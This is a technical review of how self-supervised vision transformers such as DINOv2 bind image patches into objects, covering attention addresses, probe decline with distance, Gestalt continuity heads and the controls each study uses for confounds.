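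Sabri and colleagues test whether the grouping depends on the image by replacing a head's attention maps with those it produces for a different photograph. If the head attended to the same positions in every image, the swapped maps would score just as well. They compare patches by attention address, the average image position from which a patch reads. On the held-out VOC images, the swap lowers the AUC in DINOv2 from 0.870 to 0.523. A second replacement, an artificial map in which attention fades with distance and has the same average distance as in the real head, gives 0.518. Across all eight models, the real addresses score between 0.616 and 0.876, and the two replacements score between 0.499 and 0.529. In the supervised model, the weakest of the eight, the real addresses score about 0.11 higher than the replacements.

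### Category can return through the sampling

Drawing every different-instance pair from two instances of the same category removes most of the category cue, but part of it can return when an image contains several categories. Suppose an image shows two large zebras and two people standing close together. At short offsets, most same-instance pairs might come from the zebras and most different-instance pairs from the people. A head that gives high scores to any two zebra patches would then do well, even if it doesn't distinguish one zebra from the other.

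To check this, Sabri and colleagues also balanced the actual category within each offset when testing what they call the spatial request, the part of a query that favours certain image positions whatever they contain. With the extra balancing, its AUC rose from 0.872 to 0.881 on VOC and from 0.823 to 0.841 on COCO. The increase may reflect the loss of images without enough balanced pairs (95 of 101 VOC images and 1,263 of 1,414 COCO images remained), but there is no sign of the drop that a category effect would produce.

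They also went the other way and let category back in. Here each image supplied different-instance pairs of both kinds, with the same category and with different categories, at shared offsets:

| Score at DINOv2's selected head | Other object has the same category | Other object has a different category |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of whole attention rows | 0.862 | 0.915 |
| Attention address | 0.867 | 0.850 |

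If these scores relied mainly on category, they would be near 0.5 in the first column of figures and near 1 in the second. The address score is no higher when the categories differ, but row overlap is about 0.05 higher, so an object's category has some influence on where its patches attend.

### The probe's answer weakens with distance

Singal studied how distance affects the IsSameObject probe, not attention heads. Using only pairs of patches from the same object, Singal recorded how the probe's answer changes as the patches get further apart. If the model represented objects as wholes, two patches at opposite ends of a bus should be as easy to link as two neighbouring ones.

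The main measurements use DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large on ADE20K. Singal evaluated the probes on images outside their training set. The binding probability is the probability that the probe links two patches of the same object. For DINOv3, with distance in patches and object size in number of patches, it is:

| Distance | Size 8–16 | Size 16–32 | Size 32–64 | Size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
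| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Size makes little difference once distance is fixed. Nearby patches score 0.74 at every size. Patches 15 to 22 apart score between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on size, except for one value of 0.62, which Singal attributes to the small number of pairs in that cell.

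Singal describes the decline with

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\, e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $c$ is the floor where the curve flattens out, $a$ is how far above the floor the curve starts, and $\lambda$ is the distance over which the excess shrinks to 37% of its value. As an illustration, a hand fit with $a$ = 0.31, $\lambda$ = 7 patches and $c$ = 0.49 matches the column for the largest objects to within about 0.01. At a distance of 1.5 it gives 0.31 × 0.81 + 0.49 = 0.74, and at 12.5 it gives 0.31 × 0.17 + 0.49 = 0.54. Singal's own fits explain more than 90% of the variation, but $\lambda$ changes with the choice of bins and probe, so Singal claims only that the range is finite, not that it has a particular length.

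The decline is not peculiar to one probe. Besides the bilinear probe, which corresponds to the full quadratic one of Li and colleagues, Singal trained a linear probe on the products of matching components and a small two-layer network. The fall in binding probability from pairs closer than 4 patches to pairs more than 15 apart was:

| Model | Bilinear | Linear on products | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
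| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| DINOv3 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

On COCO, the probability for DINOv3 fell from 0.69 in the nearest bin to 0.44 beyond 15 patches. Singal concludes that the decline comes from the representation, not the decoder.

The decline may come from how the probes were trained rather than from the model. All three were trained on pairs that were balanced between "same" and "different" answers but not matched for distance. Nearness is a useful cue in such pairs, with an AUC of 0.79 in COCO, so any probe that can detect it may learn to answer "different" for distant patches. All three probes could easily have learned this. Training them on offset-matched pairs would make distance uninformative, and a decline that remained would be much better evidence about the model.

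### Can a probe tell how far apart two patches are?

A patch's position can probably be read from its final features, at least in the DINO models. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover patch coordinates from the final features of several models. They used 100 microscope images of materials with no preferred direction, so that the content would not reveal position the way a bright sky does in a landscape. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average position. DINOv2-Base scored 0.76 and the small DINOv3 model 0.97, while CLIP scored 0.12 and a supervised model 0.07. On pure noise, the two DINO models scored 0.89 and 0.98.

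A bilinear probe can turn coordinates into distance. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the positions of two patches, measured from the centre of the image, then

$$\|p_i - p_j\|^2 = \|p_i\|^2 + \|p_j\|^2 - 2\, p_i \cdot p_j$$

The last term multiplies coordinates of one patch by coordinates of the other, which is what a bilinear probe does. The first two terms depend on how far each patch lies from the centre, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found that DINOv2's features also contain such a radial pattern. If the vectors also have a component that is the same for every patch, the probe can multiply the radial pattern by that component and approximate the distance between two patches.

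However, being able to read a patch's position from its features is neither necessary nor sufficient for Singal's pattern. CLIP shows a similar decline on COCO, despite the low position score of its final features. MAE has a position score of 0.79, yet its probe reached an AUC of only 0.54 in Singal's check, hardly better than chance. The comparison is loose because the two studies used models of different sizes and possibly different layers. It still suggests that part of the decline comes from content, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar features whether or not the model stores their coordinates.

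Singal calls intervening on positional information the obvious next experiment, and Pawlowsky and colleagues have built models that would suit it. They replaced the learned position embeddings of a small DINOv2 with a penalty on attention that grows with distance, then trained the model further to imitate its old outputs. The position score on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06, while segmentation of ordinary photographs stayed about as good. The penalty favours nearby patches, so a decline in grouping in this model would be hard to interpret. A second version without position encoding avoids this problem, but it relies more on local colour and texture when objects are large.

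### Is the floor above chance?

Singal regards the decline as largely expected and puts more weight on the floor. At some layers, the argument goes, distant patches of one object remain linked at a rate far above chance, which nearness can't explain. But what is chance here? The probabilities in the table are all for same-object pairs. A value of 0.55 at 20 patches is informative only if pairs from different objects at 20 patches get something lower. Three invented cases show how much depends on this:

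| What the probe knows at 20 patches | Same object | Two objects, same category | Two objects, different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Only the category | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Which individual | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The floor is 0.55 in all three. Singal does not report the rate for different-object pairs at each distance, so the floor alone can't distinguish the three. We can't use 0.5 in place of the missing rate. With equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs in training, 0.5 is a sensible answer for a probe that has no information, even about distance. A probe that had learned to treat long distance as evidence against a shared object would give every distant pair a score below 0.5. On COCO the fitted floor for DINOv3 is 0.43, which could be well above the rate for different-object pairs or no different from it.

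Singal's own interpretation is closest to the case in which the probe detects only category. Singal treats the floor as a weak signal that groups patches by class and doesn't fade with distance. The evidence is that the probe is worse at rejecting pairs from two objects when the objects share a class. This same-class deficit remained when Singal matched the pairs on distance, which rules out the case of no information for the pairs taken together. But the deficit is a single figure pooled over distances, so it could come entirely from pairs that lie close together. Singal's COCO results give this some support, since the deficit is 27.8 points for objects under 24 patches, against 10.5 overall, and fades on large ones. Singal explains the fading by saying that there is little binding of any kind at long range, which is hard to reconcile with a class signal that is supposed to remain at long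 range.

The fitted value of $c$ is also less stable than the word "floor" suggests. In DINOv2 it falls from 0.53 a quarter of the way through the network to almost zero at the output, while $\lambda$ grows from 7.1 to 15.7 patches. At the output, the declining term is still a third of its starting value at 17 patches, which is about where the data become sparse, so the fitted $c$ there is largely an extrapolation.

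The earlier study *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* uses a design that would supply the missing rate. It places two dots on the same object or on different objects, either close together or far apart, in all four combinations. Splitting the different-object pairs by whether the two objects share a category would complete the design.

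### Object size, same-class neighbours, parts and occlusion

Singal uses the limited range to explain several other results, including lower accuracy on larger objects. Accuracy on same-object pairs falls from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. At a fixed distance, binding probability hardly depends on object size, so most of the drop comes from larger objects having more pairs of patches that are far apart. Because these figures, like the floor, leave out different-object pairs, a probe that always answered "same" would score 100% on objects of every size.

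The same-class deficit is the most useful of these results for the two zebras. Across layers, it peaks at 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. It is 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on object size. A classifier that only thresholds the cosine similarity of the two vectors has a deficit of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The trained probe therefore confuses members of one class more than this classifier does, which Singal takes as a sign of a binding relation beyond feature overlap.

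The probe's deficit may instead come from its training pairs. A probe learns to use whatever separates those pairs, and if Singal's different-object pairs were like those in the reconstruction by Sabri and colleagues, hardly any contained two objects of the same category. The probe should then learn to rely on category, which would give it a larger deficit than an untrained similarity score. The deficit also varies with depth. At the other three layers Singal tested, it was 4.0 to 6.8 points in DINOv2 and 5.0 to 6.4 points in DINOv3.

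The probe links a patch on a part, such as a handle, to a patch on the whole it belongs to, such as a mug, as often as it links two patches within the whole, and far more often than it links patches of unrelated objects. Singal gives no figures for this. The finding is not very surprising, because the outline of a mug normally includes its handle, so such pairs would have been labelled "same" in the probe's training. A part also lies close to the rest of its object, and Singal doesn't mention matching these pairs on distance.

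Partly hidden objects at first seemed to bind better than fully visible ones, by about 8 to 10 points. After matching on size, the difference was 0.3 ± 0.7 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 ± 0.5 in DINOv2. Singal's explanation is that partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. This is odd because accuracy on same-object pairs falls with size, and Singal doesn't reconcile the two. The comparison is still a helpful check on the method, because the same kind of matching removes the occlusion effect but not the same-class deficit.

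### Cues and controls

Each control removes one cue and leaves others in place, so the strength of the evidence for binding depends on which controls a study combines.

| Cue | What it predicts without any object binding | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Short distance or a favoured direction | Patches of one object score higher because they are neighbours | Offset matching |
| Shared category | All zebra patches group together and separate from a truck | Same-category negatives: every different-instance pair joins two objects of one category |
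| Colour differences between individuals | A red bus separates from a white one | Identical copies of one object |
| Resemblance within an object | Striped patches link to striped patches | Unlike parts, such as the head and torso of one person |
| Unbroken outline | Patches link until an edge lies between them | Scrambled patches, rotated or moved so that the outline breaks |
| A head's fixed habits | The same regions group together in every image | Attention borrowed from another image |
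| Object size | Large objects seem weakly bound because their patches lie further apart | Comparing pairs at equal distances within one size band |

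## Do some heads follow continuous outlines?

Some attention heads in early layers give more weight to a neighbouring patch when an outline continues unbroken into it. Tartaglini and Lepori found such heads in all seven vision transformers they examined and named them Gestalt continuity heads, after the school of psychology that first described how people group what they see. The evidence that these heads exist is stronger than the evidence that they contribute to object binding.

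### Proximity, similarity and continuity

Short distance and similar colour confound tests of binding, but Gestalt psychologists studied them as the rules by which people see groups. Wertheimer (1923), in *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms*, began with a row of dots whose gaps alternate between 3 and 12 mm. People group these dots by proximity, seeing pairs with the small gap inside each pair, and most can't see the row any other way. If all the gaps are equal but the dots come in two colours, people group them by similarity, seeing dots of the same colour together. Wertheimer also drew arrangements in which people group by similarity even though the spacing favours another grouping.

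Continuity, which Wertheimer called the factor of direction, can also override proximity. In one of his figures, a vertical row of dots meets a horizontal one. The vertical dots are closer to either half of the horizontal row than the two halves are to each other, yet people see one horizontal line and one vertical line. The same happens with curves. In a photograph, people would follow the line of a zebra's back from its neck to its tail, even where the stripes on either side look different.

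Grouping cues normally work together. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) reports that the effects of proximity and similarity add up when both are present in one dot pattern. If vision transformers group patches in a similar way, continuity should be one of several contributing cues, and an experiment has to hold the others constant to measure its effect.

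### Two identical blobs

Tartaglini and Lepori drew images with two copies of a random blob, identical in shape and colour, on a plain background. The copies are 5 to 12 pixels apart, which is less than the width of a patch in any of the models, so two adjacent patches can easily belong to different blobs. For each layer, they trained a quadratic probe to predict whether two patches come from the same blob.

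They then tested the same probes on two kinds of scrambled image. In one, they rotated every patch that contains part of a blob by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, they shuffled each blob's patches among the places the blob already occupied. Both changes keep the patches' pixels and the region they fill, but break the outline. Patches from the middle of a blob are a single colour, so rotation only alters the patches at its edge.

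They repeated the experiment with open curves, lines 6 pixels thick that don't enclose anything. For DINOv2, the best accuracy in any layer was:

| Images | Intact | Scrambled (the better of the two controls) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 98.7% | 87.2% | 11.5 points |
| Open curves | 97.3% | 80.7% | 16.6 points |

Scrambling the blobs raised the error rate from 1.3% to 12.8%. All seven models lost accuracy on blobs, by 6.1 to 11.9 points. The curves are useful because breaking a blob's outline also destroys closure, another Gestalt cue, which applies to shapes that enclose a region. Open curves have no closure to lose, and accuracy fell more on them.

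On scrambled blobs, however, the probe keeps about three quarters of its lead over the 50.1% guessing baseline, so most of its success comes from other cues. Colour can't be one of them, because the blobs don't differ in colour. Distance is the most likely one, and placing the blobs close together only partly removes it. If two blobs, each four patches wide, sit side by side in one row, the row contains 12 same-blob pairs and 16 cross-blob pairs. A rule that answers "same" for patches at most two columns apart gets 10 of the same-blob pairs and 13 of the cross-blob pairs right, or 82% overall, without using any outline. Tartaglini and Lepori also name proximity as one of the remaining cues. Matching same-blob and cross-blob pairs by the offset between their patches would have removed it.

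The 11.5 points aren't a pure measure of continuity either, because the probes were trained only on intact blobs and can lose accuracy on unfamiliar images for many reasons. A second set of probes, trained on scrambled images, would help separate these causes. If their accuracy also stopped at about 87%, the missing outline would be the better explanation, but if it reached 98%, the first probes probably did worse just because they weren't trained on scrambled images.

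### Sliding one patch along the border

The probes show that continuity affects the patch vectors, but not which heads are responsible. To find the heads, Tartaglini and Lepori used images with a single blob and changed one border patch at a time. They slid the patch's contents away from the position where its piece of outline lines up with the rest. At each displacement $t$, they recorded the largest attention weight that any neighbouring border patch gave to the altered patch. They repeated this for every border patch in the image and averaged the results to get $a(t)$. Then they did it all again with the altered patch turned by 90 or 270 degrees, which gives $a_{\text{rot}}(t)$. The continuity sensitivity index at each displacement, $S(t)$, is again the first figure divided by the second, with a floor of 1. A continuity head might produce these invented values:

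| Displacement | $a(t)$ | $a_{\text{rot}}(t)$ | Ratio | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.24 | 0.06 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 pixels | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 pixels | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The index should peak at a displacement of 0, where the outline is intact, and fall off on both sides. The heads with the highest scores show this bell-shaped curve, and those with the lowest scores don't. Most of the high-scoring heads are in the first four of the twelve layers, though in DINOv2 and MAE they extend into slightly later layers. The probes' accuracy rises or peaks in roughly the same layers. This fits the idea that the heads help build what the probes detect, but many other things also change in the early layers.

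To see whether the same heads stand out on other images, Tartaglini and Lepori computed the index at a displacement of 0 for open curves and for photographed objects from ImageNet, using annotated masks to find the border patches. For the photographs, they made the control stricter by using whichever rotation drew more attention from the neighbours. They then correlated the scores of all 144 heads between each pair of the three image sets. The mean correlation over models and pairs was 0.664, which is substantial for stimuli as different as a plain blob and a photographed animal. The individual correlations varied a good deal, however, as the largest p-value, about 0.0005, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.29 for 144 heads.

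Some of the agreement may reflect differences between layers more than differences between individual heads. If early heads score high and late heads score low on every image set, the correlation will be positive even if different early heads stand out each time. In *Objects as Addresses*, for example, two other properties of DINOv2's heads correlate at 0.38 over all 144 heads but at only 0.06 within layers. Correlating the continuity scores within layers would show how much of the agreement is due to layers.

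Two untrained models with the same architecture scored exactly 1 in every layer except the first, so high scores in later layers come from training. Tartaglini and Lepori attribute the scores above 1 in the first layer to the pixel information still present there.

That exception suggests that at least some continuity heads may simply link patches that look alike. Where the outline runs horizontally along the top of a blob, three adjacent patches all show background above and blob below. Turning the middle patch by 90 degrees keeps its pixels the same but makes it look unlike its neighbours. A head that links similar patches would then give it less attention and so get a high index. Pan and colleagues found that early layers, where most continuity heads lie, tend to link similar patches. Sliding the patch doesn't distinguish linking by similarity from following the outline, because it also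 makes the patch less like its neighbours. Testing at sharp corners might, since the outline stays unbroken there while the patches on either side look quite different.

### Removing the top five heads

If continuity heads help the model bind objects, removing them should make it harder for the probe to tell the two blobs apart. For each layer, Tartaglini and Lepori took the five heads with the highest index in the preceding layers and replaced their outputs with average values. They measured the drop in probe accuracy, $\Delta$, on intact and on scrambled images, and defined

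$$\text{Selectivity} = \Delta_{\text{intact}} - \Delta_{\text{scrambled}}$$

If removing five heads lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% on intact images and from 84% to 81% on scrambled ones, the selectivity is 10 − 3 = 7 points. The subtraction is meant to remove general damage, because losing any five heads could make the vectors less useful. The remaining drop should reflect damage to the use of continuity.

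In at least one layer of every model, the removal lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact images than on scrambled ones. This difference, the selectivity, can be positive even if continuity plays no special role, because the probe has more accuracy to lose on intact images. DINOv2 starts 48.6 points above the baseline on intact blobs and 37.1 points above it on scrambled ones. If the damage erased a fifth of each margin, accuracy would fall by 9.7 points on intact blobs and 7.4 on scrambled ones, giving a selectivity of 2.3.

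The random controls deal with this better. For each layer, Tartaglini and Lepori also removed 20 random sets of five heads, drawn from the same layers and in the same numbers as the continuity heads, because removing early heads may do more damage than removing late ones, whatever their function. Removing the continuity heads typically had a more selective effect than removing the random sets, but they claim this only for at least one layer per model.

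That is an easy test to pass by chance. The plots show the middle half of the random sets, so a random set would lie above that range a quarter of the time at any given layer. If the twelve layers were independent, it would do so at least once with a probability of about 97%. The true probability is lower because the sets removed for neighbouring layers overlap, but one layer per model is still weak evidence. The comparison could also make the continuity set look less distinctive than it is. Tartaglini and Lepori point out that many models have far more than five plausible continuity heads, so some of the random sets probably contain a few. They call the selection method crude and the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

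### From an outline to a whole object

Even a perfect continuity head would only link a patch to the next one along the outline. To connect the whole outline, the model has to chain these links. A block of 5 by 4 patches has 14 patches on its edge, so the farthest patch along the outline is seven steps away. If each layer passes information one step in both directions, four layers connect a patch to four others on each side, or nine of the 14 including itself.

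Brains seem to chain such links too. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) notes that people take longer to trace longer curves, and that in the visual cortex of monkeys, extra activity spreads gradually along the curve the animal is tracing. Mollard and colleagues built a recurrent network that works this way. Its units repeatedly pass activity to their neighbours until the network settles, and after training on short curves it could also trace longer ones and fill in two-dimensional shapes. A vision transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't keep going until the outline is complete. But any of its heads can attend to patches anywhere in the image, so a later head could join two distant stretches of outline in one step if their vectors already had something in common.

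The outline also leaves out the inside of the object. Six of the 20 patches in the block touch no edge, so a continuity head has no edge to link them by. Following an outline does not show which side of it is the object, either. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied this second problem with linear probes on 25 models. The probes learned to separate a single main object from its background in photographs and were then tested on artificial images with random textures. They had a strong bias towards labelling surrounded regions as the object, a weaker bias towards convex regions, and no clear bias towards symmetric ones. The information that separates object from background was most pronounced in the middle layers, after most of the continuity heads.

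Outlines are harder to use in photographs than in images of blobs. The only edge in a blob image is the border of the blob, whereas a zebra is covered in unbroken edges that belong to its stripes. Where one zebra stands in front of another, the outline of the animal behind stops. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 50 people and more than 1,000 models of many architectures recognise everyday objects drawn only as fragments of their contours. With 35% of the fragments left, people still named half the objects correctly, while most models were barely above chance. Models trained on more images did much better (the correlation with training set size was 0.814). Naming the category doesn't measure binding, but the results suggest that many models have trouble using an outline with gaps. Tartaglini and Lepori leave open how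 much continuity contributes in natural images, where other cues are available.

Linking neighbours along an outline is therefore better seen as a possible early step in binding than as binding itself. The heads in *Objects as Addresses* that best separate two objects of the same category lie in the last layers of DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, well after most continuity heads. They may depend on outline information from the early layers, or they may separate objects mainly by position. Removing the continuity heads and measuring whether the late heads can still separate two zebras would test the connection directly, but neither study did this.

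## How do heads keep two objects of the same category apart?

In DINOv2, one late attention head keeps two zebras apart by where their patches read. Patches of zebra A tend to read from one region of the image and patches of zebra B from another, even if the animals look identical. The evidence comes from a single preprint, *Objects as Addresses*, whose most detailed analysis concerns layer 10, head 2 of the 12-layer DINOv2-Base. (The preprint numbers layers from 1 and heads from 0, so this is the third of the layer's twelve heads.)

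### Choosing the head

Sabri and colleagues started from 256 Pascal VOC images that show several objects of one category. Of these, 203 had enough pairs for the offset-matched test. They assigned alternate images to a development set of 102 and a held-out set of 101 before choosing any head.

On the development images, they scored 62,362 pairs of patches. For every head, they computed the cosine similarity between the two queries, between the two keys and between the two values, as well as the dot product of query and key and the attention weight. They also compared the residual vectors after each layer. Among the scores based on queries, keys and attention, the attention weights of layer 10, head 2 best separated same-instance from different-instance pairs.

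Sabri and colleagues deliberately used a small development set, reasoning that a few images should be enough to find heads that separate individuals if a pretrained model already has them. When they split the 203 images at random 1,000 times, the same rule picked this head every time. All those splits reuse the same photographs, so the COCO results are better evidence. The head's AUC falls from 0.795 on the held-out VOC images to 0.738 on COCO, but heads that rank high on one set also rank high on the other, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 in every model.

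### Where a patch reads and what it carries back

For DINOv2, the same-instance AUCs are:

| Score for a pair of patches | Held-out VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Residual similarity | 0.563 | 0.565 |
| Value similarity | 0.636 | 0.616 |
| Key similarity | 0.734 | 0.693 |
| Query similarity | 0.740 | 0.707 |
| Query-key dot product | 0.741 | 0.690 |
| Direct attention | 0.795 | 0.738 |
| Overlap of whole attention rows | 0.873 | 0.818 |

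The first six rows each use the layer or head that did best for that score on the development images, and the last row uses layer 10, head 2. Everything that helps determine where a patch attends separates objects of the same category better than the values do, which the head passes back to the patch.

The order is reversed for categories. Sabri and colleagues compared pairs of patches from two individuals of the same category with pairs from two individuals of different categories, again at matched offsets. At the heads they had selected for separating individuals, the values were best at distinguishing these two kinds of pairs. So the values of A's torso and B's torso are alike because both animals are zebras, while the queries help tell the two animals apart. Only 47 of the 101 held-out images contain the objects needed for the category test, so its results are based on less data.

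Residual vectors can contain information about individuals even though residual similarity scores low. A head computes its queries, keys and values from the same normalised residual vector, so anything that separates the zebras in the queries must already be in that vector, but cosine similarity may not detect it. As an invented example, suppose 95% of a vector's squared length is the same for both zebras and the other 5% has opposite signs. The cosine is then 1 within a zebra and 0.90 between the two, and small differences in texture would hide the gap. If the query matrix halves the common part and multiplies the rest by five, the cosine between the zebras drops to −0.68. The table shows what the head's matrices emphasise, and a trained probe might find as much information about individuals in the residual vectors.

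### Reading from the same place

Row overlap scores about 0.08 higher than direct attention on both sets of images, so patches of one object attend to the same places more reliably than they attend to one another.

Row overlap's advantage could come partly from lower noise. Attention in this head is sparse, so two patches sampled from the same zebra can easily have almost no attention weight between them. Row overlap uses all 196 weights in both rows, so it depends less on any single weight.

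Still, two patches with identical attention rows receive identical outputs, because the head's output for a patch is an average of the values weighted by that patch's row. If two patches of zebra A both attend to its torso in the same proportions, the head adds the same information to each. Two patches that attend only to each other would instead receive each other's values, so their outputs would still differ.

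### The attention address

To summarise where a patch reads, Sabri and colleagues take the average position of its attention. With $a_{ij}$ as the weights rescaled over the image patches and $p_j$ as the row and column of patch $j$, the attention address of patch $i$ is

$$\mu_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, p_j$$

Suppose a patch on A's head puts 0.5 of its attention on the patch at row 6, column 4, 0.3 on row 6, column 6, and 0.2 on row 8, column 5. Its address is the attention-weighted average of these positions, row 6.4, column 4.8. If a patch on A's leg has the address (6.8, 5.0) and a patch on B's head has (6.5, 10.9), the addresses of A's two patches are 0.45 patches apart, while those of the two head patches are 6.1 apart. Sabri and colleagues score each pair of patches by this distance and treat shorter distances as stronger evidence that both patches belong to one object.

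In DINOv2, a patch's address, the average position it attends to, separates objects of the same category with an AUC of 0.870 on VOC and 0.807 on COCO. The address has only two coordinates, but it works almost as well as the patch's full row of 196 attention weights. Because it is an average, it can be misleading. A patch that attends equally to the left and right edges of the image has an address in the middle, where it doesn't attend at all. The address also doesn't have to lie at the centre of the object.

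Short-range attention doesn't explain these scores, because addresses from the distance-only map and from another image's attention scored close to chance (0.518 and 0.523). In the real head, a patch's address is on average 3.36 patches away from it over the COCO images, about a quarter of the width of the 14 by 14 grid.

A shared address could link patches far apart on a large object, which seems to conflict with the probe's score weakening with distance. In Singal's example maps, the score is highest at a chosen patch and falls off across the rest of the object, and this pattern moves when a different patch is chosen. Sabri and colleagues map how similar each patch's address is to that of a patch near an object's centre, and the high values cover much of the object. But these maps are selected examples, and a direct comparison would need the AUC of the address at each distance, which the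 preprint doesn't give.

### Unlike parts and identical zebras

If an address belongs to an individual and not to an appearance, it should be the same for parts that look different. To test this, Sabri and colleagues used COCO photographs of several people in which annotators had marked points such as the nose, shoulders and knees. They assigned patches near these points to the head, torso, arms or legs. A same-instance pair joins two different parts of one person, such as head and torso, and a different-instance pair joins the same two parts from two people at the same offset. The usual position of a torso, straight below its own head, therefore gives nothing away. Across 35,100 pairs in 215 images, the AUCs are:

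| What is compared | Numbers per patch | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors | 768 | 0.651 |
| Values | 64 | 0.720 |
| Queries | 64 | 0.856 |
| Attention addresses | 2 | 0.935 |
| Whole attention rows | 196 | 0.945 |

The address does even better on the body-part test than on ordinary COCO pairs, but the two figures aren't comparable because the body-part test's stricter labelling rule leaves out most of the ambiguous patches along the border. The test also covers only people.

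The opposite prediction is that identical objects get different addresses. Sabri and colleagues cut three zebras out of COCO photographs and pasted two copies of each onto each of three natural backgrounds. In all nine combinations, each copy's patches pointed to a separate destination, and the two destinations lay in the correct order. When the researchers moved one copy, its mean address moved by 4.68 patches on average, while the other copy's moved by 0.98.

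This result rules out appearance as the explanation, but not short-range attention. If every patch in a head attended only to its neighbours, the two copies would still have separate addresses, and each address would move with its copy. The evidence against short-range attention comes from the distance-only control in photographs. The stationary copy's address also moved slightly, which shows that an address depends partly on the rest of the scene.

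Li and colleagues found that their probe increasingly merged identical cars in the later layers of DINOv2-Large, and they attributed this to the network discarding position. This head, in layer 10 of 12, separates identical zebras, so at least one late head still appears to use position.

### From the keys to a spatial request

An address shows where a head's attention lands but not how the head directs it there. Attention depends on the dot product between a query and the key at each position, so if the keys vary regularly with position, a query can favour one region whatever that region contains. Sabri and colleagues looked for such a pattern by averaging the keys of layer 10, head 2 at each of the 196 positions over the 102 development images. This removes most of the effect of image content, but some remains because certain content tends to appear in the same place, such as sky, which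 is usually at the top.

They then fitted a quadratic function of position to these average keys:

$$\bar{k}(r,c) \approx b_0 + (r\,b_r + r^2\,b_{r^2}) + (c\,b_c + c^2\,b_{c^2}) + rc\,b_{rc}$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the row and column, measured from the centre of the image in units of their standard deviation, which is about four patches. Each $b$ is a vector of 64 numbers. The fit uses no object labels. The function accounts for 91% of the variation in the average keys, compared with 67% for a linear function.

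If the fitted key replaces the real key at each position, the query's dot product with it becomes a sum of six terms. The first, $q_i \cdot b_0$, is the same at every destination, so the softmax cancels it. The other five coefficients are the spatial request of the patch:

$$\theta_i = (\alpha_i, \beta_i, \gamma_i, \delta_i, \epsilon_i) = (q_i \cdot b_r,\; q_i \cdot b_c,\; q_i \cdot b_{r^2},\; q_i \cdot b_{c^2},\; q_i \cdot b_{rc})$$

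Together they define a request map, the score that the query gives each position on the strength of the spatial pattern alone:

$$F_i(r,c) = (\alpha_i r + \gamma_i r^2) + (\beta_i c + \delta_i c^2) + \epsilon_i rc$$

Dividing $F_i$ by $\sqrt{d}$ and applying the softmax gives a predicted attention row. Its average position is the predicted address, which Sabri and colleagues call the requested destination, $\hat{\mu}_i$.

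To see why a quadratic is useful, suppose a patch of zebra B has $\beta = 8$, $\delta = -8$ and zeros elsewhere. With $\sqrt{d} = 8$, its attention is proportional to

$$e^{\,c - c^2}$$

This is a bell curve with its peak at $c = 0.5$, two columns to the right of the centre, and a standard deviation of about three columns. Attention from a patch of zebra A with $\beta = -8$ and the same $\delta$ peaks two columns to the left of the centre. With no curvature ($\delta = 0$), attention would keep rising towards the edge of the image, so the query could favour a direction but not a particular column.

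In this example, the slopes identify the zebra and the curvature is the same for both. The real requests are similar. On VOC, the two slopes alone reach an AUC of 0.871, almost as high as the full request's 0.872, while the curvature terms alone reach only 0.628. Curvature matters more for predicting where attention lands. On the 215 photographs of people, it reduces the average error of the predicted address from 2.11 to 1.90 patches.

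The requests also depend on the image and on training. Requests taken from another image reach an AUC of only 0.530 on VOC, and the same construction in an untrained network reaches 0.517.

### How well the request predicts the address

Across all patches in the 215 photographs, the requested destination explains 62% of the variation in the real addresses. Sabri and colleagues compared the two directly, without fitting anything between them. The figure includes background patches, and they report weaker agreement on the objects themselves. On the full set of 1,414 COCO images, the prediction is off by 1.74 patches on average. Using the prediction for the same position in another image gives an error of 2.59, so part of each address reflects where a patch at that position usually reads.

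The rest of the attention comes from what the fitted keys leave out. If $e_j$ is the difference between the real key of patch $j$ and its fitted version, the full score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot b_0 + F_i(r_j, c_j) + q_i \cdot e_j$$

The last term multiplies the predicted weight of patch $j$ by $e^{\,q_i \cdot e_j/\sqrt{d}}$ before the softmax rescales the row. If the term is 8 for a striped patch and 0 for a grass patch at an equally favoured position, the striped patch gets 2.7 times as much attention. The remainder contains everything specific to the image, such as texture and category, and the errors of the quadratic fit.

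This remainder doesn't seem to help the head tell individual objects apart. On COCO, the request has an AUC of 0.823, while the real address, which includes the effects of content, has a slightly lower AUC of 0.807. Content may matter more for choosing what to read within the region.

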